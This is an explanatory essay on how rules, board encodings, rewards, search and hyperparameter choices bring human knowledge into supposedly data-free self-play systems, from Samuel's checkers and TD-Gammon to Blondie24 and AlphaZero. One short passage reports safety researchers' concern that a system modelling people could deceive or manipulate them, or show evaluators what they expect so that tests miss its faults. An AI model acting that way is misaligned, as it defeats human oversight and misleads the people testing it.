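# Human knowledge hidden in the rules, representations and rewards of data-free training

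## Training without human data, and how human knowledge can still enter

Data-free training builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system without using records of human behaviour or human text. The system generates its own experience by playing a game against itself, acting in a simulated world, or trying to prove theorems and keeping what worked. Developers often describe such a system as starting *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank slate"), meaning that it begins with no knowledge of its subject. But people still write the game's rules, the simulator, the scoring formula and the tests, and their knowledge can reach the system through these.

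The best-known claim of this kind is DeepMind's 2017 statement that AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go, had learned "without human examples or guidance". In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) called the claim overstated. Investors still fund the approach. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that a start-up valued at $5 billion hopes to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Its cofounders include David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo papers.

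### Learning from reward

Most data-free systems rely on reinforcement learning, in which a learning program, the *agent*, interacts with an *environment*, a game or simulated world. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment's current *state* and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a number, the *reward*. A person usually writes the *reward function*, the formula that determines this number. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, whereas in supervised learning a program studies examples that come with the correct answer, such as labeled photographs.

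The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Training changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. A reward may arrive only at the end, as in chess, so many methods also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return that each state will lead to. The agent also has to *explore*, sometimes trying actions that look inferior, because otherwise it would never correct a mistaken estimate. Some agents can plan ahead using a *dynamics model*, which predicts what follows from an action. Programmers can write this model by hand, or the agent can learn it. Settings that someone fixes outside training, such as γ, are *hyperparameters*.

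In *self-play*, an agent plays against a copy of itself. Both improve together, so the agent always faces an opponent of about its own strength and needs no records of expert games.

### What "data-free" and "tabula rasa" cover

Researchers use the term "data-free training" for different arrangements. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a language model (a program that predicts and writes text) play two roles, a challenger that writes instructions and a solver that answers them. The method needed no further training examples and did about as well as ordinary training on a ready-made set of instructions. The two resulting models won 40.6% and 40.9% of comparisons against the model they started from. However, that model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had already been trained on a great deal of human text, and another ready-made model supplied the reward.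 The researchers also wrote seven criteria for scoring each exchange, including whether the user would probably like the response's form and style. They added this score because some runs without it degenerated into nonsense; with one reward model, the solver began answering most queries in Python code.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that meets a strict definition of data-free training, unlike the one from Kuba and colleagues. It starts with two neural networks (mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters) set to random values. A generator writes short computer programs, a machine runs them to produce strings of bytes, and a learner tries to predict each next byte. The generator is rewarded for programs at the edge of what the learner can currently predict. The researchers train neither network on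 text, images or recordings from the outside world. Yet the learner's predictions of real text, images and music improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power, in models of up to 25 million parameters.

### A program that learns noughts and crosses

For example, a program can learn noughts and crosses by self-play. It keeps a table with one number V for each position, which estimates the final score for X, where a win is 1, a draw is 0.5 and a loss is 0. Before training, V is 0.5 for every unfinished position.

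The program plays both sides. On X's turn it looks up all the positions that a legal move could produce and moves to the one with the highest number; on O's turn it takes the lowest. It breaks ties at random, and about one move in ten is a random move, for exploration. After every other move it shifts the number of the position it has just left, s, a little towards the number of the position it has reached, s′:

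V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, here 0.1.

The squares are numbered 0 to 8, from the top left along the rows. In one possible first game, X takes 0, O takes 3, X takes 1, and O, which rates all replies equally, takes 4. X then wins by completing the top row with 2. The updates before this move changed nothing, since every number was 0.5. The update after the win raises the number for the position before the winning move to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. When the same situation comes up again, O avoids square 4, because 0.55 is worse for O than 0.5. O may then try 5, 6, 7 and 8 in later games and lose each time. After these five losses, O's best-rated reply is square 2, which blocks the row.

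If X threatens two rows at once, however, every reply by O leads to a loss. The numbers of all the replies therefore go up, and then the number of the position itself rises too. X begins to aim for such positions, although nobody has programmed in anything about blocking or double threats.

The programmer has still supplied a good deal of knowledge. The table below sorts it into six *channels*, the routes by which human knowledge enters a system.

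| What the programmer supplies | Choice in this program | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves and the end of a game | Players alternate on empty squares until someone has three in a line or the board is full | Rules |
| Encoding of the board | Nine numbers: 0 for empty, 1 for X, 2 for O | Representation |
| Score | 1 for a win by X, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a win by O | Reward |
| Opponent and starting position | A copy of the program; always the empty board | Curriculum |
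| Form of the learner | A table that starts at 0.5, the update formula, a look one move ahead | Architecture |
| Learning rate and exploration rate | 0.1 and one move in ten, after trying several values | Selection and evaluation |
| Stopping rule and final test | Stop after 50,000 games; then play against a perfect opponent | Selection and evaluation |

The curriculum channel covers anything that determines which tasks the learner meets and in what order. The architecture channel covers the learner's structure and planning method. In the selection and evaluation channel, a person runs several versions, compares them on a test and keeps one. This channel is the least visible because it leaves no trace in the finished program. The test is easy to set for noughts and crosses, because two perfect players always draw. In *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, Lomont (2024) ran a perfect program against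 itself for 100,000 games, and all of them were draws.

Marcus proposed a coarser division, writing cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of built-in algorithms, built-in representations, built-in knowledge and experience. He argued that in a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. The formula has no separate term for the reward or for the choice among finished versions, although Marcus complained that builders of neural networks rarely acknowledge that the number of layers, the learning rate and the training curriculum are also built in.

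### How much a single choice can matter

Building human knowledge of symmetry into the encoding of a tic-tac-toe board reduces the number of positions to store. Nine squares with three possible contents allow 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which never occur in a legal game. Lomont's program, which follows every legal line of play, found 5,478 different positions. A player can also rotate or reflect the board without changing anything that matters, which gives eight versions of a typical position. Storing only one version of each cut the count to 765. Dubberly (2019) reached the same two figures by removing illegal boards from a list of 6,046 and then removing symmetric duplicates. A reply to Gustafson's *Visualizing the game graphs of Tic-Tac-Toe-like games* quotes the counts for each number of marks on the board from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and these counts (1, 3,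 12, 38, 108, 174, 204, 153, 57, 15) also add up to 765.

The table shrinks a little more than sevenfold, not eightfold, because some positions, such as a lone X in the centre, look the same after a rotation. With the smaller table, the program has three opening moves to learn about (corner, edge and centre) instead of nine, and what it learns about one corner applies to all four. The program did not have to discover this symmetry because the programmer had already noticed it. Without the shortcut, the program should end up playing just as well, but only after more games. The shortcut could harm its play against an opponent who makes mistakes in only one corner, since the smaller table treats all four corners as the same.

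Other choices determine what the program learns rather than how fast it learns. For example, if the programmer swaps the scores for winning and losing, the same code learns to lose.

In larger systems, the effect of a design choice is harder to guess, so researchers have to measure it by replacing that part and training again. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for several common settings. In a toy environment of nine states in a row, agents learned well with a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse outside that range. An agent that adjusted its own discount factor matched the best fixed setting, even though it started from the poor value of 0.95. The researchers then tested agents on 28 new control tasks without further tuning. On many of these, an agent with several self-adjusting parts did better than one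 whose settings people had worked out for Atari video games, so those settings contained knowledge about Atari.

Even the strict experiment by Cowsik and colleagues depended on choices of this sort. They first considered rewarding the generator for strings that are hard to predict, but saw that random bytes would earn that reward without teaching anything. They chose their final reward after comparing several at small scale. They also chose the programming language, which has eight basic instructions and ten shorthand ones. Because nothing in the self-generated data shows which hyperparameters are good, they picked the ones that gave the best predictions on web text and DNA, which they describe as "limited leakage". Human text therefore helped decide which models they kept, though only through a handful of settings and not through the networks' training.

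### Inductive bias and the No Free Lunch theorem

A result from learning theory shows that there is at least one channel that even a careful designer cannot close. A learner's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that make it favour some generalisations over others before it has any data. The full noughts-and-crosses table is biased towards treating each position as unrelated to every other, so it leaves an unvisited one at 0.5, while the smaller table is biased towards carrying results over between mirror images. These biases matter little in a game where the program can visit every position. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so a program's play depends almost entirely on how it generalises from the few it has visited.

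Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that no bias is best for all problems. His theorem, now known as a No Free Lunch theorem, concerns supervised learning and counts errors only on cases outside the training examples. Loosely put, for any two learning algorithms A and B there are as many possible problems on which A makes fewer errors as there are problems on which B does. If every case has one of two labels, and every way of assigning the labels is equally likely, then for every algorithm A

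average error of A on unseen cases = 1/2,

which is what a coin toss would achieve.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a no-free-lunch example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each day, from the days before, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. Its average error rate over the eight histories is therefore (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/8 = 1/2. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" does no better than "tomorrow will be the opposite", because after any sequence of mornings, half of the remaining histories confirm a prediction and half contradict it.

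The calculation does not show that all learning methods are equally good in practice. It gives every conceivable pattern equal weight, which, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool rather than a description of the world, and concludes that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually applied to. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise ties the theorem's practical relevance to how well real problems fit a learner's bias. It still follows, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept, that a procedure that turns data into predictions must have some inductive bias.

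Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that the bias need not be knowledge of the particular task, because a single universal bias towards simple patterns is enough for every problem that has some structure to find. Wolpert replies to such arguments that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which problems will come up. He is right, but the assumption is a very general one, and a designer can build it in without knowing anything about Go or about people. An experiment by Cowsik and colleagues suggests what a designer gives up by choosing a more general bias. They compared their self-play system with one that learned from artificial data generated by hand-designed grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. The grammar-based system predicted text and computer code better, while the self-play system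 did much better on images, music and speech.

Every system inherits something, so it is more useful to ask what a particular system inherited, how much its results depended on that, and whether any of it concerns people. The noughts-and-crosses program inherited everything in the table above. Its play depends heavily on the rules and the score and hardly at all on the symmetry, and none of its numbers describes how people think or choose. Some safety researchers care about this last point because a system that has learned how people think and judge could use that knowledge to deceive or manipulate them, which is part of the case for building AI without human models. They also worry that a system with this knowledge could learn to show its human evaluators what they expect to see, in which case tests would no longer reveal its faults.

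## Checkers and backgammon programs that taught themselves, 1959 to 2001

Self-play is much older than AlphaGo Zero. Between 1959 and 2001 it produced good programs for checkers (draughts) and backgammon, and the developers recorded in some detail what they had built in by hand.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote one of the first programs that learned a game by playing against itself. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that in 8 or 10 hours of playing time it could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. He had given it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of measurements that seemed relevant to the game. The sense of direction was a small reduction in the score of distant outcomes, which made the program hurry when winning and stall when losing. Several of his early attempts at learning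 failed because he had not handled this properly.

The measurements went into a formula for judging positions. The program looked several moves ahead, assumed that each side would choose its best move, and scored the positions at the end of each line of play with a weighted sum:

score = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a *term*, a number the program can read off the board, and each c is a weight the program learned. Samuel wrote 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. One counted a player's men on eight central squares. Another gave credit for holding the "Triangle of Oreo", a defensive group of three squares, and another for a chance to attack two pieces at once.

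For training, the program played as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept its formula fixed during a game and took over Alpha's if Alpha did well enough. After each move, the program compared the score it had given Alpha's previous position with the score that look-ahead now produced. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, so the terms that had counted in favour of the position gained weight and the others lost it. As in the noughts-and-crosses program, a later estimate corrected an earlier one. Terms that repeatedly proved the least useful went back to the reserve list, and others replaced them.

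Samuel did not let the program change one further term, the difference in the number of pieces. He fixed its sign and counted a king as one and a half ordinary men. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers. Without a fixed term, learning could also become meaningless, because the program might choose a formula that only counted the squares on the board. That score never changes, so there would be no error to correct.

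The human-written terms seem to have mattered a great deal. Samuel tried several ways of scoring positions without the usual checkers concepts, including one based only on how the pieces were spread about the axes of the board, but none worked. With the human-written terms, the program approached the level of "a better-than-average player" within 28 games of self-play, although it could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel also left some knowledge out on purpose, such as standard openings.

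Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms, but wrote that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised". Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported no progress on this. The learning method had soon reached a plateau because of the limits of the "man-generated list" of terms. Samuel had consulted some of the best players in the world to improve the list, but they were mostly unable to put their knowledge into words.

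Samuel therefore improved the program in other ways, and most of these brought in more human knowledge. He noticed that strong players switch back and forth between promising lines of play, and he wrote a search procedure that did the same. He also had the program study about 250,000 positions from recorded games between masters. To measure agreement with the masters, he counted the alternative moves that the program rated below the master's move (L) and those it rated equal or higher (H), and calculated

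C = (L − H)/(L + H),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for none. The old weighted sum levelled off at 0.26. A new system of tables, which scored combinations of terms together, reached 0.48. By 1967, then, the best version of the program learned from human games and was no longer data-free, and people still wrote all of its terms.

### TD-Gammon without expert features

The first convincing case of a game program finding its own terms came in backgammon. Two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A piece alone on a point is called a *blot*, and the opponent can hit it and send it back to the start. Two or more pieces on a point are safe and block the opponent.

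Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built Neurogammon, a neural network that learned from a database of expert games. Its inputs included features he designed by hand to capture expert concepts. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then tried self-play instead in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), which led to the program TD-Gammon.

The network receives a position and produces an estimate Y of the outcome, such as White's probability of winning. After each roll of the dice, the program picks the legal move with the best estimate for the side to move. It then adjusts its weights w by a method called temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ):

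wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

The difference Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ and the learning rate α have the same roles as in the noughts-and-crosses update. The gradient ∇Yₖ gives, for each weight, how much the estimate for position k would change if that weight increased slightly. The program uses it to determine which weights to adjust and in which direction. The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions in the game.

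Suppose White's estimated chance rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, so the formula multiplies the gradient for the position just left by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. It multiplies the gradient for the position before that by 0.007, the one before that by 0.0049, and so on. This pushes all these estimates upwards, the latest one the most. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. With λ = 0 and a table instead of the network, the formula becomes the update rule of the noughts-and-crosses program.

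In the run that Tesauro called "knowledge-free", the inputs described only the number of pieces of each colour at each location and whose turn it was. The weights started at random values, so both sides played at random at first, and early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60. Tesauro had expected little more than a baseline for judging more sensible methods. But the best network, with 40 hidden units (nodes between the inputs and the output), learned to play well after 200,000 training games. The training took two weeks on a workstation. The network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, whereas untrained networks won about 1% and Neurogammon won 65%. When it played Neurogammon directly, each won half of the 10,000 games.

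Self-play also beat human examples in a closer comparison. Tesauro trained networks of the same design on more than 15,000 positions in which an expert had marked the best move. The best of these networks won only 59.4% against Gammontool, and it lost to the self-taught network by 45% to 55%. He suggested that a network that imitates an expert may steer into complicated positions it cannot judge, while a self-taught network at least gets practice in the positions its own style leads to.

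Some hidden units had become feature detectors of the kind Samuel had wanted. One responded to which side was ahead in the race, and another to Black's chances of a successful attack. Tesauro had chosen the number of units and how they were connected, but not what they measured.

Still, the program received some help beyond the rules. Tesauro tuned α and λ, and his encoding of the board suited the game. For each colour and each point on the track, the network had one input for a single piece, one for two pieces, one for three, and one for any number beyond three. A blot, a lone piece that the opponent can hit, therefore had its own input. Tesauro (1995) explained in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a weighted sum of these inputs can express ideas like "blots are bad". The network learned such a sum first, and with it already played better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro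 expected this to work less well in chess or Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it. He did not report a full-game run that encoded each point as a single number, so it is unclear how much the encoding helped. But the encoding contained far less knowledge than Samuel's 38 terms, because it did not specify which arrangements are good.

### What the hand-made features added

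Tesauro next gave the self-play network Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability that the opponent would hit a blot. In a conference paper with the same title as the 1992 article, he reported that the new network won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. But the new network also had 80 hidden units instead of 40 and trained for over 300,000 games instead of 200,000. Larger networks with more training did better in his other experiments, so the features probably account for only part of the improvement.

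All numbered versions of TD-Gammon included these features. Tesauro tested them against some of the best players in the world:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | Lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players, including former champions | 38 | Lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | Lost by 1 point |

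Version 2.0 had also trained for much longer than 1.0 and looked further ahead before choosing a move, so self-play, expert features and search all contributed to its near-draw with Robertie, a former world champion. The knowledge-free network was a good intermediate player, and Tesauro reported no matches between it and grandmasters.

The scores also depended on decisions about doubling, which TD-Gammon never learned to make. In backgammon a player can offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must either accept or give up the game at the current stake. Tesauro left doubling out of the training and afterwards added a procedure that fed the network's estimates of the position into a theoretical doubling formula that people had worked out in the 1970s. Robertie thought that the program still made minor errors in doubling.

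TD-Gammon's inputs included expert concepts, but it learned through self-play how much weight to give them, and some of its preferred moves differed from standard expert play. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a blot exposed to build a strong point quickly. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. Some top players tried this in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play for those rolls.

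### Was it the learning algorithm or the game?

Temporal-difference learning did not soon bring comparable results in other games, which led Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair to suspect that backgammon itself deserved much of the credit. In 1996 Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, tested this by replacing Tesauro's learning algorithm with a very simple one called hill-climbing. They used a network with almost the same inputs as his, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all of which started at zero. Each generation went as follows:

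1. Add a little random noise to the weights of the current champion to produce a challenger.
2. Let the two play a few pairs of games, with the same dice rolls in both games of a pair and the order of play reversed.
3. If the challenger wins enough games, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

The method uses no gradients or estimates of the outcome, and the only information it takes from a game is who won. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a public program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. The best result was about 45%. Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had not been essential to Tesauro's success.

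They credited self-play and the dynamics of backgammon instead. Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched, but in other games it often fails because the players can settle into a narrow style or endless draws, and then nothing pushes either of them to improve. This is less likely in backgammon, where dice force the players into varied positions and draws are impossible. Luck can also change who is winning until late in the game, so a bad early move rarely makes the rest of the game useless for learning.

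Two years later, Pollack and Blair supported two parts of this explanation with measurements in a longer paper, *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. They had their final network play itself and replayed many positions with different dice. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. They also trained networks against fixed opponents of three different strengths, and all of these networks did worse than those trained by a self-play version of the same procedure. Nobody in this exchange tried the most direct test, which would be to change the rules of backgammon, for example by making the rolls predictable, and retrain.

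Hill-climbing needed some human help too. Pollack and Blair required the challenger to win three games out of four at first, five out of six after 10,000 generations, and seven out of eight after 70,000. They chose when to make these two changes by watching their first run. When they repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule, only one run produced a competitive player. They then made the test stricter only when challengers succeeded more than 15% of the time, and all ten new runs worked, though none did quite as well as the original. They had also added an input indicating when the game had become a pure race.

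Pollack and Blair did not have access to Tesauro's 1992 networks, so they judged indirectly that their player was close to those networks in strength. In his reply, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested the old networks directly against PUBEVAL. The one with 20 hidden units, the same number as in the hill-climbing experiment, won 55.7% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, roughly the distance between an average player and a world-class one.

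Pollack and Blair had also pointed out that in the 1992 tests Gammontool's code played the final race for both sides, which hid a weakness of Tesauro's networks. This made little difference in the new tests, where the larger network won 61.1% when PUBEVAL played the race for both sides and 60.2% when the network played the whole game itself.

Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs, in which each input has the same effect whatever the rest of the board looks like. PUBEVAL consists of two such sums, and hill-climbing did not beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games. When it stopped improving, its weights were still too small for it to behave as anything but a weighted sum. This is good evidence for his explanation, though he presented it as a working hypothesis.

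The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached about the same level. Temporal-difference learning clearly added a lot, probably by finding patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. But Tesauro called it surprising that hill-climbing worked at all. Starting from zero weights, with no expert games or expert features, this crude procedure learned to win two games in five against a program trained on expert judgement. Much of the early progress therefore seems to come from the game and the encoding. Tesauro had himself named the dice as a key ingredient. Backgammon's rules, which people developed over many centuries, thus defined what the program had to learn and also happened to make self-play an effective way of learning it.

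Pollack and Blair drew a broader lesson that does not depend on who was right in their dispute with Tesauro. Once researchers have refined an environment and an encoding until a learning method works well, they should also try the weakest possible method with the same environment and encoding. The difference in results shows how much the learning method contributed.

### Blondie24

Checkers has none of the features that Pollack and Blair thought helped self-play succeed in backgammon. It has no dice, and good players often draw. Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel nevertheless used self-play to develop a strong checkers program, known as Anaconda and later as Blondie24. They kept a population of neural networks, had them play each other, removed the lowest scorers and made slightly altered copies of the rest. Pollack and Blair had noted that this kind of learning usually needs a population,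 because a single champion can get stuck too easily.

HPCwire (July 2000) reported that the program knew "only the rules of checkers and a few basics" and had to learn without help, even from its programmers. Skycak (2022), in *Reimplementing Blondie24*, traces the program to two papers whose titles use similar language. The first, from 1999, has "without Relying on Expert Knowledge" in its title. The second is Chellapilla and Fogel (2001), *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*. Its abstract makes a narrower claim, that the program did not use features that would normally require human expertise. The program used the raw positions of the pieces and the difference in the number of pieces. After several hundred generations, it was competitive with human experts, one level below master.

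The piece count is the same quantity that Samuel had fixed by hand. Any beginner knows that having more pieces helps, so it hardly counts as expertise, but it is knowledge about how to win and not just a rule. As Samuel pointed out, a player loses by being unable to move, and the piece count is only a guide to who that will be. In Blondie24 the count went straight to the network's output, so the networks did not have to learn the most important term in Samuel's formula.

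Chellapilla and Fogel also built the layout of the board into the network. In the 2001 version, the first layer had one unit for every square block of the board, from 3×3 up to the full 8×8, for a total of 91 units (36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1). The blocks gave the network information about which squares are next to each other, which a network that receives only a list of the 32 squares has to learn from the results of games. This is knowledge of geometry rather than strategy, and it would be just as useful in many other board games.

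The program also had a hand-written search procedure, which looked four moves ahead during training (counting each side's moves separately) and assumed that both sides would play their best moves. The network only evaluated the positions at the end of each line. Search makes a piece count much more useful, because a program that looks ahead can detect most captures in advance and avoid losing pieces for nothing. A program with no learning can therefore play sensible checkers by counting pieces and searching.

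The most informative opponent for Blondie24 was a program that had the search and the piece count but no evolved network. Chellapilla and Fogel found that the evolved network played better than this program, both when the two searched to the same depth and when they had equal computing time. Evolution had therefore added information about good positions that was not in the piece count. The comparison does not show whether the networks would have reached the same level without the count. Blondie24 used almost none of Samuel's 38 terms, but it kept the piece count, which he had considered part of the definition of the task.

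## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: what was supplied besides the rules

Like Blondie24, AlphaGo Zero combined self-play with a hand-written search, but it had no counterpart to Blondie24's piece count. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced AlphaGo Zero. Two months later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

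Both teams described the learning as *tabula rasa*, but each also published a list of the game knowledge its program used, so readers can check the claim item by item.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with parameters θ, which start at random values. The network receives a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where 1 is a win.

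Before each move, the program plans with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root. For each move a from a position s in the tree, it stores the number of visits N, the average value Q of the positions that followed, and the probability P that the network gave the move. It then repeats three steps, 1,600 times per move in AlphaGo Zero:

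1. Select: starting at the root, follow the move with the highest Q + U until the path leaves the tree.
2. Evaluate: add the new position to the tree and ask the network for its p and v.
3. Back up: for every move along the path, add 1 to N and include v in the average Q.

The term U is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

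The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that c = 1 and that the search has visited only two moves from the root, 100 times in total. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 20 visits and an average value of 0.08. The bonus is 0.5 × 10/81 ≈ 0.06 for A and 0.2 × 10/21 ≈ 0.10 for B. Adding the average values gives totals of 0.16 for A and 0.18 for B, so the search visits B next. If the new position has a value of 0.5 for the player, B's average rises to (20 × 0.08 + 0.5)/21 = 0.10. Thirty other moves with a probability of 0.01 each have a total of 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, so the search doesn't visit them yet.

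When the search ends, the share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π. In the example, A has 79% and B has 21%. These are usually much better than the network's own probabilities, because the search has looked ahead. The program plays a move according to π and continues until both sides pass, one side resigns or the game reaches a length limit. The rules then determine the winner, z, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network to reduce the *loss*, a measure of its errors:

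l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first part penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. If the player in the example went on to win and the network had estimated v = 0.1, this part is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second part penalises differences between the network's probabilities and the search's. This part is about 0.9 in the example and would fall to about 0.5 if the two matched. The third part penalises large parameters, with a constant k setting the strength of the penalty, so that the network does not just memorise its games.

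The network learns to predict the search's results, and a better network makes the next search stronger. At first the network's outputs are meaningless, and the only reliable information is who won, which the rules determine. The estimates probably become good for positions near the end of a game first, and then for earlier ones, as they do in noughts and crosses.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days and reached 5,185 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Without search, playing the move it assigned the highest probability, the same network was rated only 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Facebook's replication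 of AlphaZero, found that doubling the search added about 200 points even for the finished network.

Much of the playing strength therefore depends on a search procedure that people wrote. The search may contribute even more to training, because it also produces the targets π, but switching it off after training does not measure that contribution.

### The two lists of domain knowledge

Silver and colleagues listed as domain knowledge what someone would have to replace for AlphaGo Zero to learn a different game. The table below uses the six channels from the first section to compare their list with the one for AlphaZero.

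| Knowledge | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact rules inside the search | The same | Rules |
| End of game and score | 722-move limit; Tromp-Taylor scoring | Limits from typical game length; a draw in chess and shogi, Tromp-Taylor scoring in Go | Rules, reward |
| Shape of the board | 19 × 19 grid as input | Grids for positions and for chess and shogi moves | Representation, architecture |
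| Special rules | Earlier positions and colour to move | Also castling, repetition and moves without progress | Representation |
| Symmetry | Rotations and reflections | None | Representation, architecture |
| Exploration | The same noise throughout | Noise scaled to the number of legal moves | Selection and evaluation |

The exact rules are the most important thing supplied. The search uses them to determine which moves are legal, what position follows each one and who has won, so the program never plans with an incorrect model of the game. DeepMind's later program MuZero had to learn a dynamics model instead.

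Under the Chinese rules of Go, the players decide at the end which stones are "dead" (certain to be captured) and remove them before counting. This takes judgement, and the score is unclear if the game stops before the borders between territories are closed. Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor rules in training, which score the board exactly as it stands, but used Chinese rules for all tournament and evaluation games. The program thus trained for a slightly different goal from the one it was tested on, and had to learn to capture dead stones before passing. This probably did little harm, because extra moves in one's own territory don't lower the score under Chinese rules.

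The length limits are guesses about how long a sensible game should take. In Go, the limit is two moves for each of the 361 points. In chess and shogi, the AlphaZero team based the limit on typical game length. The rules of chess don't require this particular limit, but the team scored any longer game as a draw, even if one side would have gone on to win.

The inputs gave the network the information required to apply the rules. AlphaGo Zero received 17 grids of zeros and ones, called planes. Eight showed the current player's stones in the last eight positions, eight showed the opponent's, and one showed whether Black or White was to play. The network needs earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions. It needs the current player's colour because White receives extra points for moving second, called *komi*, which are not visible on the board.

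AlphaZero's input for chess had 119 planes. Of these, 112 described the last eight positions, with twelve planes per position for the six kinds of piece on each side and two for repetitions. The other seven gave the colour, the move number, each side's castling rights (four planes) and the number of moves without progress, which matters because a game is drawn after 50 such moves. None of the planes contained a judgement about what is good, so AlphaZero had to discover that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Samuel's checkers program and Blondie24 had both started with the corresponding fact that a king is worth more than an ordinary piece.

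The grid suits a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small filters, here covering 3 × 3 points, everywhere on the board. Such a network treats neighbouring points as related from the start, and what it learns about a shape in one place carries over to other places. Go is a good match, as Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero paper, because its rules are the same across the board and depend on which points are adjacent. Chess and shogi fit less well because, for example, pawns only move forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move. The same architecture worked for all three games, so a close match seems unnecessary.

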